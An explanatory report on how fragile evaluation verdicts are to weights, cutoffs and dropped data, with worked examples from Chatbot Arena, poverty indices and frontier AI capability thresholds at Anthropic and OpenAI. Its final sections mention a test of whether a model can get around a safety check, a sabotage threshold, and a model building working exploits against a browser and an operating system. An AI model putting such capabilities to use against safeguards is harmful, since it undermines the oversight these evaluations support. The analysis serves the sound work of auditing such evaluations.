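Instead of changing the rule, an evaluator can keep it and ask how little of the data would have to disappear for the result to change. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, did this for Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model *i* beats model *j* is

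1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

where θᵢ and θⱼ are the two models' scores. The fitted scores are those that make the actual votes most likely.

Trying every possible deletion is impractical. With 57,477 votes, there are 1.65 billion ways to remove just two. The method therefore uses a shortcut:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Estimate how much the leader's advantage over a rival would change if each vote counted slightly less.
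3. Remove the votes that do most to support that advantage, up to a set limit.
4. Fit the scores again and check whether the order has reversed.

Removing two votes was enough to change the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that better questions and judges explain the difference. But they also found that rankings are more fragile when scores are close, and MT-bench compared only six models, so a larger gap at the top may be part of the reason.

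The last step refits the scores exactly, so any reversal it finds is real. But the estimates in the second step can be wrong about which votes to remove, so the method may miss a fragile ranking. The method also describes the worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The finding mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied.

For a count of tests, the evaluator can find the fewest results whose deletion would flip the verdict without a search. Suppose Systems A and B's evaluator gave every system 100 tasks per test. System A got its fourth pass with 51 successes. Removing two of them leaves 49 of 98, which still passes, but removing three, out of 600 results in total, leaves 48 of 97 and flips the overall verdict. The system that scored 90, 88, 85, 84, 10 and 5 per cent also passed exactly four tests, so leaving out any one of those four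 would flip its verdict too, as it would System A's. But the evaluator would have to delete 69 individual results to flip it.

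## Proving that a verdict holds for every reasonable choice

Random draws can miss the weights that flip a verdict. When each test's weight stayed between half and one and a half times an equal share, only 0.3 per cent of weightings put System C above the cutoff. An evaluator who drew 100 weightings at random from this range would find no flip about three times in four. For a single case, the evaluator can instead calculate the worst weighting to prove whether any weighting in a stated range changes the verdict.

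Proving that a verdict holds for every reasonable weighting requires limits on the weights. Suppose a system passes five tests and fails one, and the cutoff is somewhere between 0 and 1. If the failed test has nearly all the weight, the score is close to 0 and below the cutoff, but if a passed test has nearly all the weight, the score is close to 1 and above it. The same is true of any system with at least one pass and one failure, so only a system that passes everything or nothing keeps its verdict under every weighting. The intersection rule is an exception, because it puts any system with a failure below the cutoff as long as every test has some weight.

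### The worst weights for one system

Suppose the evaluators agree that each of the six tests should weigh between 0.10 and 0.25. To prove that a system is above the cutoff, they need the lowest score these weights allow:

minimise Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*g*ⱼ

subject to Σⱼ *w*ⱼ = 1 and 0.10 ≤ *w*ⱼ ≤ 0.25 for every test

where *g*ⱼ is 1 for a test the system passed and 0 for one it failed. To prove that a system is below the cutoff, they maximise the same sum. Mathematicians call this a linear programme, because the score and the limits are all weighted sums, and standard software solves such problems almost instantly.

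This problem is easy to solve by hand. Giving every test the minimum weight of 0.10 uses 0.60 of the total and leaves 0.40 to distribute. To find System A's lowest score, the evaluator first raises its two failed tests to the maximum of 0.25, which takes 0.30. The remaining 0.10 must go to the four passed tests, which then weigh 0.50 in total.

| System | Tests passed | Lowest score | Score with equal weights | Highest score | Verdict at a cutoff of two thirds |
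|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 | always above |
| A | 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | depends on the weights |
| C | 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | depends on the weights |
| D | 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | always below |

Systems B and C both have a margin of 1/6, but only B's verdict holds for every allowed set of weights. B would fall below the cutoff only if its one failed test had more than a third of the total weight, which is outside the allowed range. An evaluator could bring C up to the cutoff by lowering the weight of each of its three failed tests from 0.167 to 0.111 and dividing the difference among the three tests it passed.

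The evaluator can also prove that a verdict of "above" holds for a whole range of pass marks and cutoffs by checking only the highest of each, with the worst weights. This works because a higher pass mark can only remove passes, and a higher cutoff can only remove verdicts of "above". System B scored 80, 75, 70, 62, 53 and 30 per cent. With a pass mark of 50, its verdict of "above" holds for any cutoff up to 0.75. With a pass mark of 55, System B passes only four tests, and its lowest score falls to 0.50, the same as System A's. To allow for measurement error as well, the evaluator can count every undetermined test as failed when trying to prove "above", and as passed when trying to prove "below".

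### The smallest change that flips a verdict

An evaluator who has no agreed range can ask how far the weights would have to move. If *w*ⱼ are the original weights and *w*′ⱼ the new ones, the amount of weight that moves is

δ = ½ Σⱼ |*w*′ⱼ − *w*ⱼ|

The sum is halved because it counts each bit of moved weight twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. The smallest flipping change is the smallest δ that reverses the verdict. Moving weight from a passed test to a failed one lowers the score by the amount moved, so the smallest flipping change equals the margin. It is 1/3 for System D, 1/6 for C and just over 1/6 for B. For System A, any shift from a passed test to a failed one is enough.

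This changes if the weights can't move freely between indicators. In the global MPI, the indicators within a group share its weight equally, so an analyst can move weight only between groups. The third of UNDP's imaginary households has one of the two health deprivations, neither of the education ones and four of the six in living standards. Its score is therefore *H*/2 + 2*L*/3, where *H* and *L* are the weights of health and living standards. The smallest shift that flips its verdict is from living standards to education. Each percentage point moved lowers the score by only two thirds of a point, so the analyst has to move more than 8.3 points to overcome a margin of 5.6 points.

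Checking three weightings can also prove that a verdict holds for a whole range of group weights. Suppose each of the three groups must have between 25 and 50 per cent of the weight, the range that the 2019 study of the index treated as plausible. The three most extreme weightings each give one group half the weight and the other two a quarter each. Every other weighting in the range is a mixture of these three, and a household's score is the same mixture of its three scores under them. A household that is poor under all three is therefore poor throughout the range, and one that is not poor under any of them is not poor anywhere in it.

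UNDP's first household, in which a child has died and the family cooks with solid fuel, scores 0.29, 0.17 and 0.21 at the three corners. All three scores are below the one-third cutoff, so the household doesn't count as poor under any plausible weighting. The third household scores 0.42, 0.29 and 0.46, so it no longer counts as poor when education has half the weight.

The ten indicators allow 1,024 combinations of deprivations. Checking the corners of the set of plausible weights shows that 714 combinations always classify a household as poor and 70 never do. The verdict on the other 240 depends on which plausible weights the analyst picks. The share of households with one of these 240 combinations could be higher or lower than 240 in 1,024, because some combinations are much more common than others.

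### The most favourable weights for each country

The same approach can find the weights that give a country its highest rank. The OECD's Better Life Index compares 36 countries on eleven dimensions, including income, safety and work-life balance, and lets visitors to its website choose the weights. Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016), in *Rank-optimal weighting*, worked out the highest rank each country could reach with the weights that suited it best.

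Rankings are harder to calculate than verdicts against a fixed cutoff, because new weights also change the other countries' scores. For each other country, Lorenz and colleagues added a variable that is 1 if the chosen country scores at least as high and 0 otherwise. They then looked for the weights that maximized the sum of these variables.

With the 2014 data, 19 of the 36 countries could come first under some choice of weights. Poland ranked 26th with equal weights but first when safety had two thirds of the weight and education one third. Germany could rise from 12th to first with carefully chosen weights on six dimensions, although its lead was only 0.01 on a ten-point scale. Austria could reach second but not first. Mexico could climb from 35th to seventh because its people report fairly high satisfaction with life. Chile was relatively weak on every dimension and could get no higher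 than 21st.

The figure of 19 overstates how many countries could reasonably claim to be the best, because the weights that put a country first typically count only about three dimensions and set the rest to zero. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the idea that a good life has many dimensions, and they suggest requiring a minimum weight for each. But some of their results are informative even without such minimums. For example, no set of weights would put Austria first.

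### Comparing groups at every cutoff

Checking the corners is enough to judge one household, but not to compare the share of poor people in two regions. Suppose the cutoff is 0.3. In the first region, a third of the people have every health deprivation, a third have every education deprivation, and a third have every living standards deprivation, and nobody is deprived in more than one of these dimensions. In the second region, half the people have every deprivation and half have none. At each corner, 33 per cent of the first region and 50 per cent of the second are poor. With equal weights, everyone in the first region scores one third, so 100 per cent of them are poor and the order reverses.

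Alkire and Santos compared countries under equal weights and three alternative weightings, which were exactly these corners. A comparison that holds under all four may still fail for the weightings in between.

Economists have therefore looked for dominance conditions, which are conditions on the data that guarantee a comparison for a whole class of rules. The simplest one keeps the weights fixed. In 2010, Casilda Lasso de la Vega proved a result that Azpitarte, Gallegos and Yalonetzky (2020), in *On the robustness of multidimensional counting poverty orderings*, take as their starting point. Let *H*(*k*) be the share of people whose score is at least *k*. Region 1 has no more poverty than region 2 at any cutoff if

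*H*₁(*k*) ≤ *H*₂(*k*) for every *k* above 0 and up to 1

This condition guarantees the verdict for the poverty rate and for every index that meets four basic requirements: it treats everyone alike, does not depend on the size of the population, ignores changes among people who are not poor, and falls when a poor person's score falls. The condition is easy to check because *H* changes only at scores that someone could have. With six equally weighted indicators, there are six cutoffs to compare.

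Alkire and colleagues give an example with four people in each group. The scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 in the first group and 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 in the second. At a cutoff of 0.25, 75 per cent of the first group and 100 per cent of the second are poor. At 0.5 the shares are 50 and 100 per cent, and at 1 they are 25 and 50 per cent. The first group has less poverty at every cutoff.

Sometimes the order depends on the cutoff. Suppose everyone in one town has half of the deprivations, while in another town half the people have all of them and half have none. The first town has a higher poverty rate at a cutoff of 0.5 and a lower one at any higher cutoff. Lasso de la Vega's second condition can settle some of these cases. It replaces *H*(*k*) with the average score, counting people who are not poor as zero, which is how UNDP calculates the MPI value. This average is 0.5 in both towns at a cutoff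 of 0.5, and at higher cutoffs it is 0 in the first town and 0.5 in the second. The first town is therefore never worse, but the guarantee covers only indices that give priority to the people with the most deprivations.

### Every weighting and every cutoff

Both of these conditions have to be checked again whenever the weights change. Yalonetzky (2012), in *Conditions for the most robust multidimensional poverty comparisons using counting measures*, looked for conditions that hold for all weights, cutoffs and pass marks at once. With two indicators, one group has no more poverty than another under all of these choices if and only if, at every pair of pass marks, it has no larger share of people below both marks and no larger share below at least one.

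With three or more indicators, Yalonetzky's method works only for the union and intersection rules. Under the intersection rule, the group must have no larger share of people who fall below every pass mark, wherever the marks are set. Under the union rule, the average score is a weighted average of the shares of people deprived in each indicator, so checking each indicator separately at each pass mark is enough to compare average scores.

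Intermediate rules are harder because one deprivation can make another matter either more or less, while Yalonetzky's method requires this effect to be always in the same direction. Suppose a person is poor if deprived in at least two of health, schooling and housing. Losing access to schooling makes someone poor if they have exactly one of the other deprivations, but makes no difference if they have neither or both.

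Yalonetzky applied the conditions to 26 European countries, using education, self-reported health and the ability to keep the home warm. Austria, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom each had less poverty than at least three other countries under both extreme rules, but most of these results were not statistically significant at the 10 per cent level. For most pairs of countries, such as Austria and Belgium, the poverty ranking depended on the measure.

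Azpitarte and colleagues solved the problem for intermediate rules by keeping the pass marks fixed. Weights and cutoffs can take infinitely many values, but they produce only a finite number of rules (four when there are two indicators). One region has no more poverty than another under all weights and cutoffs if and only if its poverty rate is no higher under each of these rules.

Take three invented regions and two indicators, health and schooling.

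| Share of people deprived in | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health only | 12% | 17% | 10% |
| Schooling only | 8% | 1% | 10% |
| Both | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Adding up the relevant rows gives the poverty rate under each rule.

| A person is poor if deprived in | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Health, with or without schooling | 17% | 22% | 20% |
| Schooling, with or without health | 13% | 6% | 20% |
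| At least one | 25% | 23% | 30% |

North has a lower poverty rate than South under all four rules, so no choice of weights and cutoff can reverse their order. East also has a lower rate than South at every cutoff if the two indicators have equal weights, because equal weights allow only the first and last rules. But if health has a weight of 0.6 and the cutoff is 0.5, anyone deprived in health counts as poor, and East has a higher rate than South.

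Azpitarte and colleagues also give some shortcuts. A region cannot have less poverty under every rule if a larger share of its people are deprived in any one indicator, or in all of them at once. East fails this check on health. A second shortcut is that a region has no more poverty under any rule if it is not higher in any row of the first table. North does not meet this condition, since more of its people are deprived in health only, yet it still passes the full test. Failing the second check therefore does not prove that a comparison isn't robust.

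The number of rules in the full test grows quickly, from 4 with two indicators to 18 with three, 166 with four and 7,579 with five. With four or more indicators, the test includes some rules that no weights can express (18 of the 166 with four indicators). A comparison can fail on one of these rules even though every possible choice of weights and cutoff supports it, so passing the test is then sufficient for robustness but not necessary.

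### Poverty in Australia and Peru

Azpitarte and colleagues first applied their test to Australia, using a survey of more than 7,000 households. They used three indicators: an income below 60 per cent of the median, too few assets to stay above the income poverty line for three months, and at least three signs of financial hardship in a year, such as missing a rent payment or going without meals.

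| People deprived in | 2002 | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18.47% | 16.55% | 18.21% |
| Assets | 8.36% | 6.97% | 7.39% |
| Financial hardship | 6.65% | 4.93% | 5.89% |

For each pair of years, they calculated the difference in the poverty rate under all 18 rules and divided it by its standard error. They called a comparison robust only if the weakest of the 18 differences was statistically significant. By this standard, poverty fell between 2002 and 2006, since the weakest difference was 3.45 standard errors. The comparisons of 2010 with 2002 and with 2006 both failed, with a weakest difference of 0.50 standard errors.

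Under all 18 rules, the estimated poverty rate was lowest in 2006, higher in 2010 and highest in 2002, although Azpitarte and colleagues conclude that the order of the years in these two comparisons depends on the choice of index, cutoff and weights. Their figures support only the weaker claim that some differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Between 2002 and 2010, for example, the share of people with low incomes fell by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A larger survey might have shown that these comparisons were robust too.

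The results for Peru were far less stable. Azpitarte and colleagues compared its 25 provinces on education, housing, access to services, and the number of children and older people per working-age household member. With equal weights, 71 of the 300 pairs of provinces kept the same order at every cutoff, or 79 for indices that give priority to the poorest. When the weights could vary freely, only 3 pairs did: Lima had less poverty than Huánuco and Junín, and La Libertad had less than Huánuco.

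With equal weights, the rainforest province of Ucayali had more poverty than 18 other provinces at every cutoff, but when the weights were allowed to vary, it was not robustly poorer than any of them.

A comparison failed the test if the difference was not statistically significant under even one of the 166 rules, including those that weights cannot express. As in Australia, a failure therefore does not mean that some rule reversed the order. The test also allows extreme weightings, such as one in which the number of dependants almost entirely determines the result. A province with severe deprivation in education, housing and services could fail to count as robustly poorer than another just because its households have fewer dependants.

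### Widening the weights gradually

Between one fixed weighting and complete freedom, an evaluator can widen the range step by step and record when a comparison reverses. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, do this for indices that are weighted averages, such as the Human Development Index. Their range keeps a share 1 − ε of the original weights and lets anyone distribute the remaining share, ε, as they like:

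*w* = (1 − ε)*w*⁰ + ε*v*

where *w*⁰ is the original weighting and *v* is any other. At ε = 0 only the original weights are allowed, and at ε = 1 everything is. A small ε therefore expresses high confidence in the original weights. The robustness of a comparison is the largest ε at which no weighting in the range reverses it.

To calculate it, let *a* be the leading country's advantage under the original weights, and let *b* be its largest deficit on any single indicator. The worst weighting puts all of the free share on that indicator, so the robustness is

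*r* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If the leader has no deficit on any indicator, *r* is 1. Suppose one country is ahead of another by 0.06 on health and 0.03 on education but behind by 0.03 on income. With equal weights, its overall lead is 0.02, so *r* is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.03), or 40 per cent. At that value, income weighs 0.6 and the other two indicators 0.2 each, and the countries' overall scores are equal.

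In a 2009 version of the paper, Foster and colleagues reported that some country comparisons in the Human Development Index were fully robust to changes in weights while others were quite fragile. Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices*, link the number of robust comparisons to how closely the indicators agree. With two indicators and no ties, a comparison is fully robust exactly when both indicators rank the two countries in the same order. If Kendall's tau between the indicators is 0.6, 80 per cent of comparisons are fully robust.

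The same range can also be used to test a verdict against a cutoff. System B stays above two thirds as long as no more than 20 per cent of the weight is free. System C stays below two thirds until a third of the weight is free, and System D until half is. By this measure C's verdict is more robust than B's, whereas with weights between 0.10 and 0.25, B's verdict held for every choice and C's did not. The results differ because Foster and colleagues' range has no separate upper limit on a single weight, so all of the free share can go to the one test that B failed. An evaluator therefore has to justify the shape of the range as well as its width.

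### How wide should the range be?

Economists disagree about how strict a robustness test should be. Azpitarte and colleagues criticise the usual practice of recalculating an index with a few other weights and cutoffs. They don't object when those alternatives are meaningful in themselves, but they call the practice a "limited and arbitrary" basis for general claims about robustness, since an untested choice could still reverse the result. This can happen even inside a narrow range, as in the example of the two regions, whose order was the same at every corner but reversed in the middle.

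The economists behind the MPI think that requiring dominance over all choices is too demanding. In the 2019 study, Alkire, Kanagaratnam and colleagues call the expectation of "global insensitivity" to the parameters "theoretically unsubstantiated". Nobody proposes to measure poverty almost entirely by bicycle ownership, so a reversal under such a rule matters little. They add that dominance tests often give no answer, which leaves policymakers "without counsel", and that surveys are rarely large enough to test more than three indicators. In *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, Alkire, Foster and colleagues say that testing every cutoff may be "excessively stringent" and suggest testing a narrower range, such as 0.2 to 0.4.

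These tests are hard to apply in practice to an index like the MPI, which has ten indicators. Even with six indicators, the full test would involve more than 7.8 million rules. The simpler check, which compares the share of people with each exact combination of deprivations, would involve 1,023 combinations for the MPI, and many of these would include very few households in a survey.

An evaluator can restrict the range of weights and cutoffs and still test every choice within it, which weakens the objection of principle. With three indicators, a cutoff of one half and every weight below a half, the only possible rule is that any two indicators are enough, so a single comparison replaces eighteen and covers infinitely many weightings. Azpitarte and colleagues say that conditions for restricted weights and cutoffs are possible, but they leave a general method to future research. The linear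 programme already provides a general method for verdicts on a single household or AI system.

In the 2019 study, Alkire, Kanagaratnam and colleagues argue that the range of choices tested should reflect the views of everyone with a stake in the measure, including officials, taxpayers and poor communities, and that reasonable people in a plural society will disagree about it. A test over the range they could all accept would show which disagreements affect the result. But there is no agreed standard for how wide the range should be or what share of comparisons should hold across it. Alkire and colleagues call for more research on such standards in their paper on the revised index.

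## Verdicts on frontier AI models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, regularly have to decide whether a new model has reached a dangerous level of ability. They publish many of their tests and pass marks, so outsiders can often work out which changes to the set of tests or the pass marks would have changed a verdict.

### From a description to a decision

A capability threshold starts as a description in words. Until early 2026, the AI company Anthropic had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher employed remotely by the company. Testing this directly would mean giving a model the job, so Anthropic chose shorter research tasks and set a cutoff score for each. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, specialist teams run the tests and write a report,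 another internal team criticises it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

Many of the tasks are ones an entry-level researcher should be able to do, so a model that fails is probably not a replacement for one. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model could replace a researcher, because the job also involves planning, judgement and weeks of sustained work.

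A rule-out test also becomes less useful as models improve, and developers eventually call it saturated. Suppose a model with the dangerous ability would fail a test 5 per cent of the time, and a model without it 80 per cent of the time. A failure then divides the odds that the model has the ability by 16. If later models without the ability fail only 10 per cent of the time, a failure only halves the odds, and a pass raises them by just 6 per cent.

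This differs from a plain count. If every test were necessary for the ability, one clear failure would be enough for a verdict of "below", as under an intersection rule. But passing every test would not be enough for "above". Experts therefore have to judge any model that doesn't clearly fail a test.

Anthropic also uses the highest score that any version of the model achieved during training. This is the cautious choice in a test for danger, because it makes a pass more likely.

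### The tests that Claude Opus 4.6 passed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and judged that it had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, although the model passed most of the automated tests for it.

| Test | Mark | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | 427 times, or 190 with the standard software | yes |
| Forecasting, medium version | error of 5.8 or less | 5.76 | yes |
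| Forecasting, hard version | error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 | no |
| Improving a weaker model's results on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 | yes |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times | yes |
| Training a four-legged robot to move, two versions | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 | yes |
| Writing a compiler, basic cases | 90% | 98.2% | yes |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 65.8% | no |
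| A set of research tasks, weighted average | 0.6 | 0.6124 | yes |

Every row but the last belongs to a suite of six tests. Opus 4.6 passed four of the six if the harder versions of the forecasting and compiler tests count, and all six if the easier versions do. Anthropic names only forecasting as an exception in its summary, which suggests that it counts five passes. With a cutoff of five out of six, the verdict would therefore depend on which versions of the tests are counted.

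Anthropic estimates that the complex compiler cases represent about 40 hours of human work. Under strict rule-out logic, if every entry-level researcher could do that work, this one failure would have been enough to keep the model below the threshold. Anthropic did not make that argument, but considered the suite saturated or nearly so and decided to stop using it.

The most striking result is the 427-fold speed-up that Opus 4.6 achieved with an experimental scaffold, the software that runs a model and gives it tools. With the standard scaffold, its best result was 190-fold. Both results exceed the formal threshold of 100, but only the first exceeds 200 and 300, which Anthropic estimates represent about 8 and 40 hours of expert work. If the threshold were set at either of those higher figures, the verdict would depend on the scaffold. Anthropic took the gap between the two results as a sign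 that existing tools were limiting the model's performance.

The result in the last row was close. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out AI R&D-4, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored 0.604. Anthropic weights the tasks by their quality and by how well they cover important research skills, but the system card gives neither the weights nor the scores on each task. A small change in the weights could have put Opus 4.6 below 0.6. For example, if 2 per cent of the weight moved from a task with a score of 0.9 to one with a score of 0.2, its total would fall to 0.598.

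Opus 4.6 also narrowly missed a mark for an easier threshold, which concerns software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 problems, just short of the 22.5 required. Taken literally, the results place the model below the easier threshold but don't rule out that it reached the harder one. The miss made no practical difference because Anthropic had already adopted the precautions for the easier threshold.

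### A survey of 16 staff

Most of the tests were saturated, so the decision rested mainly on a survey. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether, within three months, better scaffolding and tools could enable Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace one.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Anthropic reports that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the end, none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

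Anthropic had not fixed a cutoff in advance, though it expected a model at the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all areas of its research. At first, 31 per cent of the staff gave positive answers, so Opus 4.6 would have been above the threshold with a cutoff of a quarter but below it with a cutoff of half. After the follow-up, it would have been below the threshold with either cutoff.

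METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that relied on this survey. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five people never directly answered that the model fell short, but Anthropic had counted that person as a negative. The accurate result was 15 negative answers and one person without a direct answer. The correction matters only under a very strict rule, such as one that counts a single positive answer as enough.

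METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40 per cent, the survey would still have shown no positive answers, even though a 40 per cent chance of crossing the threshold would not be reassuring. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people give any percentage.

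The survey's title and wording could also have encouraged staff to say that the model fell short, and following up only the worrying answers could have biased the result in the same direction. METR considered these problems minor, and saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five. It also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work, because such judgements had been unreliable in its earlier experiments with software developers.

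METR's broadest objection is that Anthropic's survey asked about full replacement of researchers, when AI could speed up research dangerously without it. For example, AI could run and analyse every experiment while people choose the direction. A survey about full replacement would miss this even with more respondents.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a risky field of science. The verdict was probably right, but METR did not think that Anthropic's published evidence was enough to establish it. (Anthropic had the power to veto publication of the review, and METR reports that it made no redactions.)

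### Rewording the thresholds

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. A model just below the threshold therefore did not qualify, but the policy gave no number for the required margin.

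In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this system, explaining that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected (Anthropic, 2026). It described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in.

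The new policy still has thresholds, but they no longer trigger fixed lists of safeguards. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it makes its case on how large the risks are and whether its safeguards are adequate. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. A narrow verdict therefore has less effect than before, but readers have to assess an argument instead of checking a result against a threshold.

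The wording of the threshold for automated research still matters a great deal. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, a model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress was at least twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help. The second condition applied only if automation was a plausible cause of the speedup and the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

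Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, progress meets the threshold only if it is also twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly. Suppose that earlier rate was 1 unit a year, and that progress is now 1.2 units a year with AI but would have slowed to 0.5 without it. Progress is then 2.4 times the rate without AI, which is enough for the April version, but only 1.2 times the earlier rate, so it falls below the threshold in the July version.

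Anthropic made this change deliberately. It argues that the threshold is meant to detect AI progress that feeds on itself, and that if AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the trend may well continue at a steady pace. That purpose is reasonable, but with this change a company could depend heavily on AI for its research and still be below the threshold.

Rewording a threshold can also move unchanged models above it. A separate threshold in the new policy covers AI systems with enough access and independence to do serious damage through sabotage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes this threshold as similar in spirit to AI R&D-4, but adds that several past models would probably cross it.

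### Known and novel weapons

Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use, while only approved users can use Mythos 5. Anthropic judged the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones.

By a plain count, the model met the mark on two of the four automated tests for known weapons. It scored 0.91 against a mark of 0.80 on a long task, and 0.56 against an expert average of 0.22 on a set of questions. It missed the mark on another long task, where it scored 0.77 against 0.80, and on a test of whether it could get around a safety check.

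Anthropic nevertheless treated the model as having this capability. It had been unable to rule the capability out for earlier, weaker models, and said it would need compelling evidence to treat this one differently. One of the missed marks is also weak evidence of the model's ability. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored 0.81 on the same task, just above the mark. Anthropic attributes the newer model's lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps worth credit under the grading scheme.

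Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for previous models. It listed the evidence on each side instead of counting tests.

The strongest evidence for crossing the threshold came from a harmless exercise on protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI models. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

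Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The evidence is thin, because with only six teams, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference. All six teams also used the model, so the exercise cannot show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

However, expert testers found that the model was weak at producing new ideas and had poor strategic judgement. It tended to carry out plans even after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic also could not test the designs in a laboratory. It gave less weight to good test results because AI models often do worse in real work than in well-defined tests.

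In another test, on analysing and designing genetic sequences, Anthropic set two marks based on 57 skilled people. The lower mark was the score that a quarter of them exceeded, and the higher was the best person's score. Mythos 5's average exceeded the lower mark, and in one of eight attempts it produced a better design than the best person's. An evaluator could therefore call the model a strong professional or a world-leading expert, depending on which mark they used and whether they counted the average or the best attempt.

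The wording of the threshold changed on 26 May, two weeks before the release, according to Anthropic's (2026) list of policy updates.

| | April wording | Wording from 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| Help the model must give | significantly help a capable team | replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could do the whole job without recruiting one |
| Potential harm | far beyond COVID-19 | comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

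The new wording requires more help from the model but less severe harm. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is close to the level of help the April wording required, so the model might well have met that part of the older definition. The April wording also required harm far beyond that of COVID-19, which could still have kept the model below the threshold. The published evidence does not show which verdict it would have received.

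Anthropic said it made the change to track the danger more closely. It thinks the model may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. If replacing an expert in any one area were enough, the verdict could have been "above". But the actual threshold covers the whole process from design to use, so strength in a few areas does not make up for weakness elsewhere.

The verdict mattered less than it would have under the old policy. Anthropic gave Fable 5 new filters that restrict advanced biology, although it had judged the model below the threshold. It also judged the later Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, a verdict it says it holds "with some uncertainty".

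### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI grades its models' ability to attack computer systems, with "High" and "Critical" as the top levels. In late 2025, its system cards used three kinds of cyber test: security puzzles, attacks on known software flaws, and attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI expected a High model to do well on all three, but said that doing so would not prove a model was High. A model that was weak on one kind of test therefore stayed below High, as under an intersection rule.

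Such a rule produces fewer false alarms but more misses. If each test detects a truly High model 80 per cent of the time, and the results are independent, the model passes all three only 51 per cent of the time. Similar tests tend to give the same result, which makes misses less common, but the chance of passing all three cannot exceed the chance of passing the hardest one.

The Critical threshold has the opposite structure, since a model needs only one of two abilities to meet it. The first is finding previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and developing working attacks on them without human help. The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a general goal.

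OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert opinion. The verdict was in effect "undetermined", but OpenAI immediately tightened security, extended its monitoring to all work in which Astra acted as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

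On 1 September the verdict became "above", although the definition had not changed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the decision to further evidence and describes three main results.

Astra first scored 100 per cent on a public test of attacking known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Finally, experts had it attack a browser and an operating system, both well protected. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

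The first result would have been weak evidence on its own because of the possible leak and because a perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. The expert-led work is closer to the wording of the threshold, but OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" systems without a minimum number. An evaluator who required successful attacks on ten different systems could not have reached a verdict from the published results alone.

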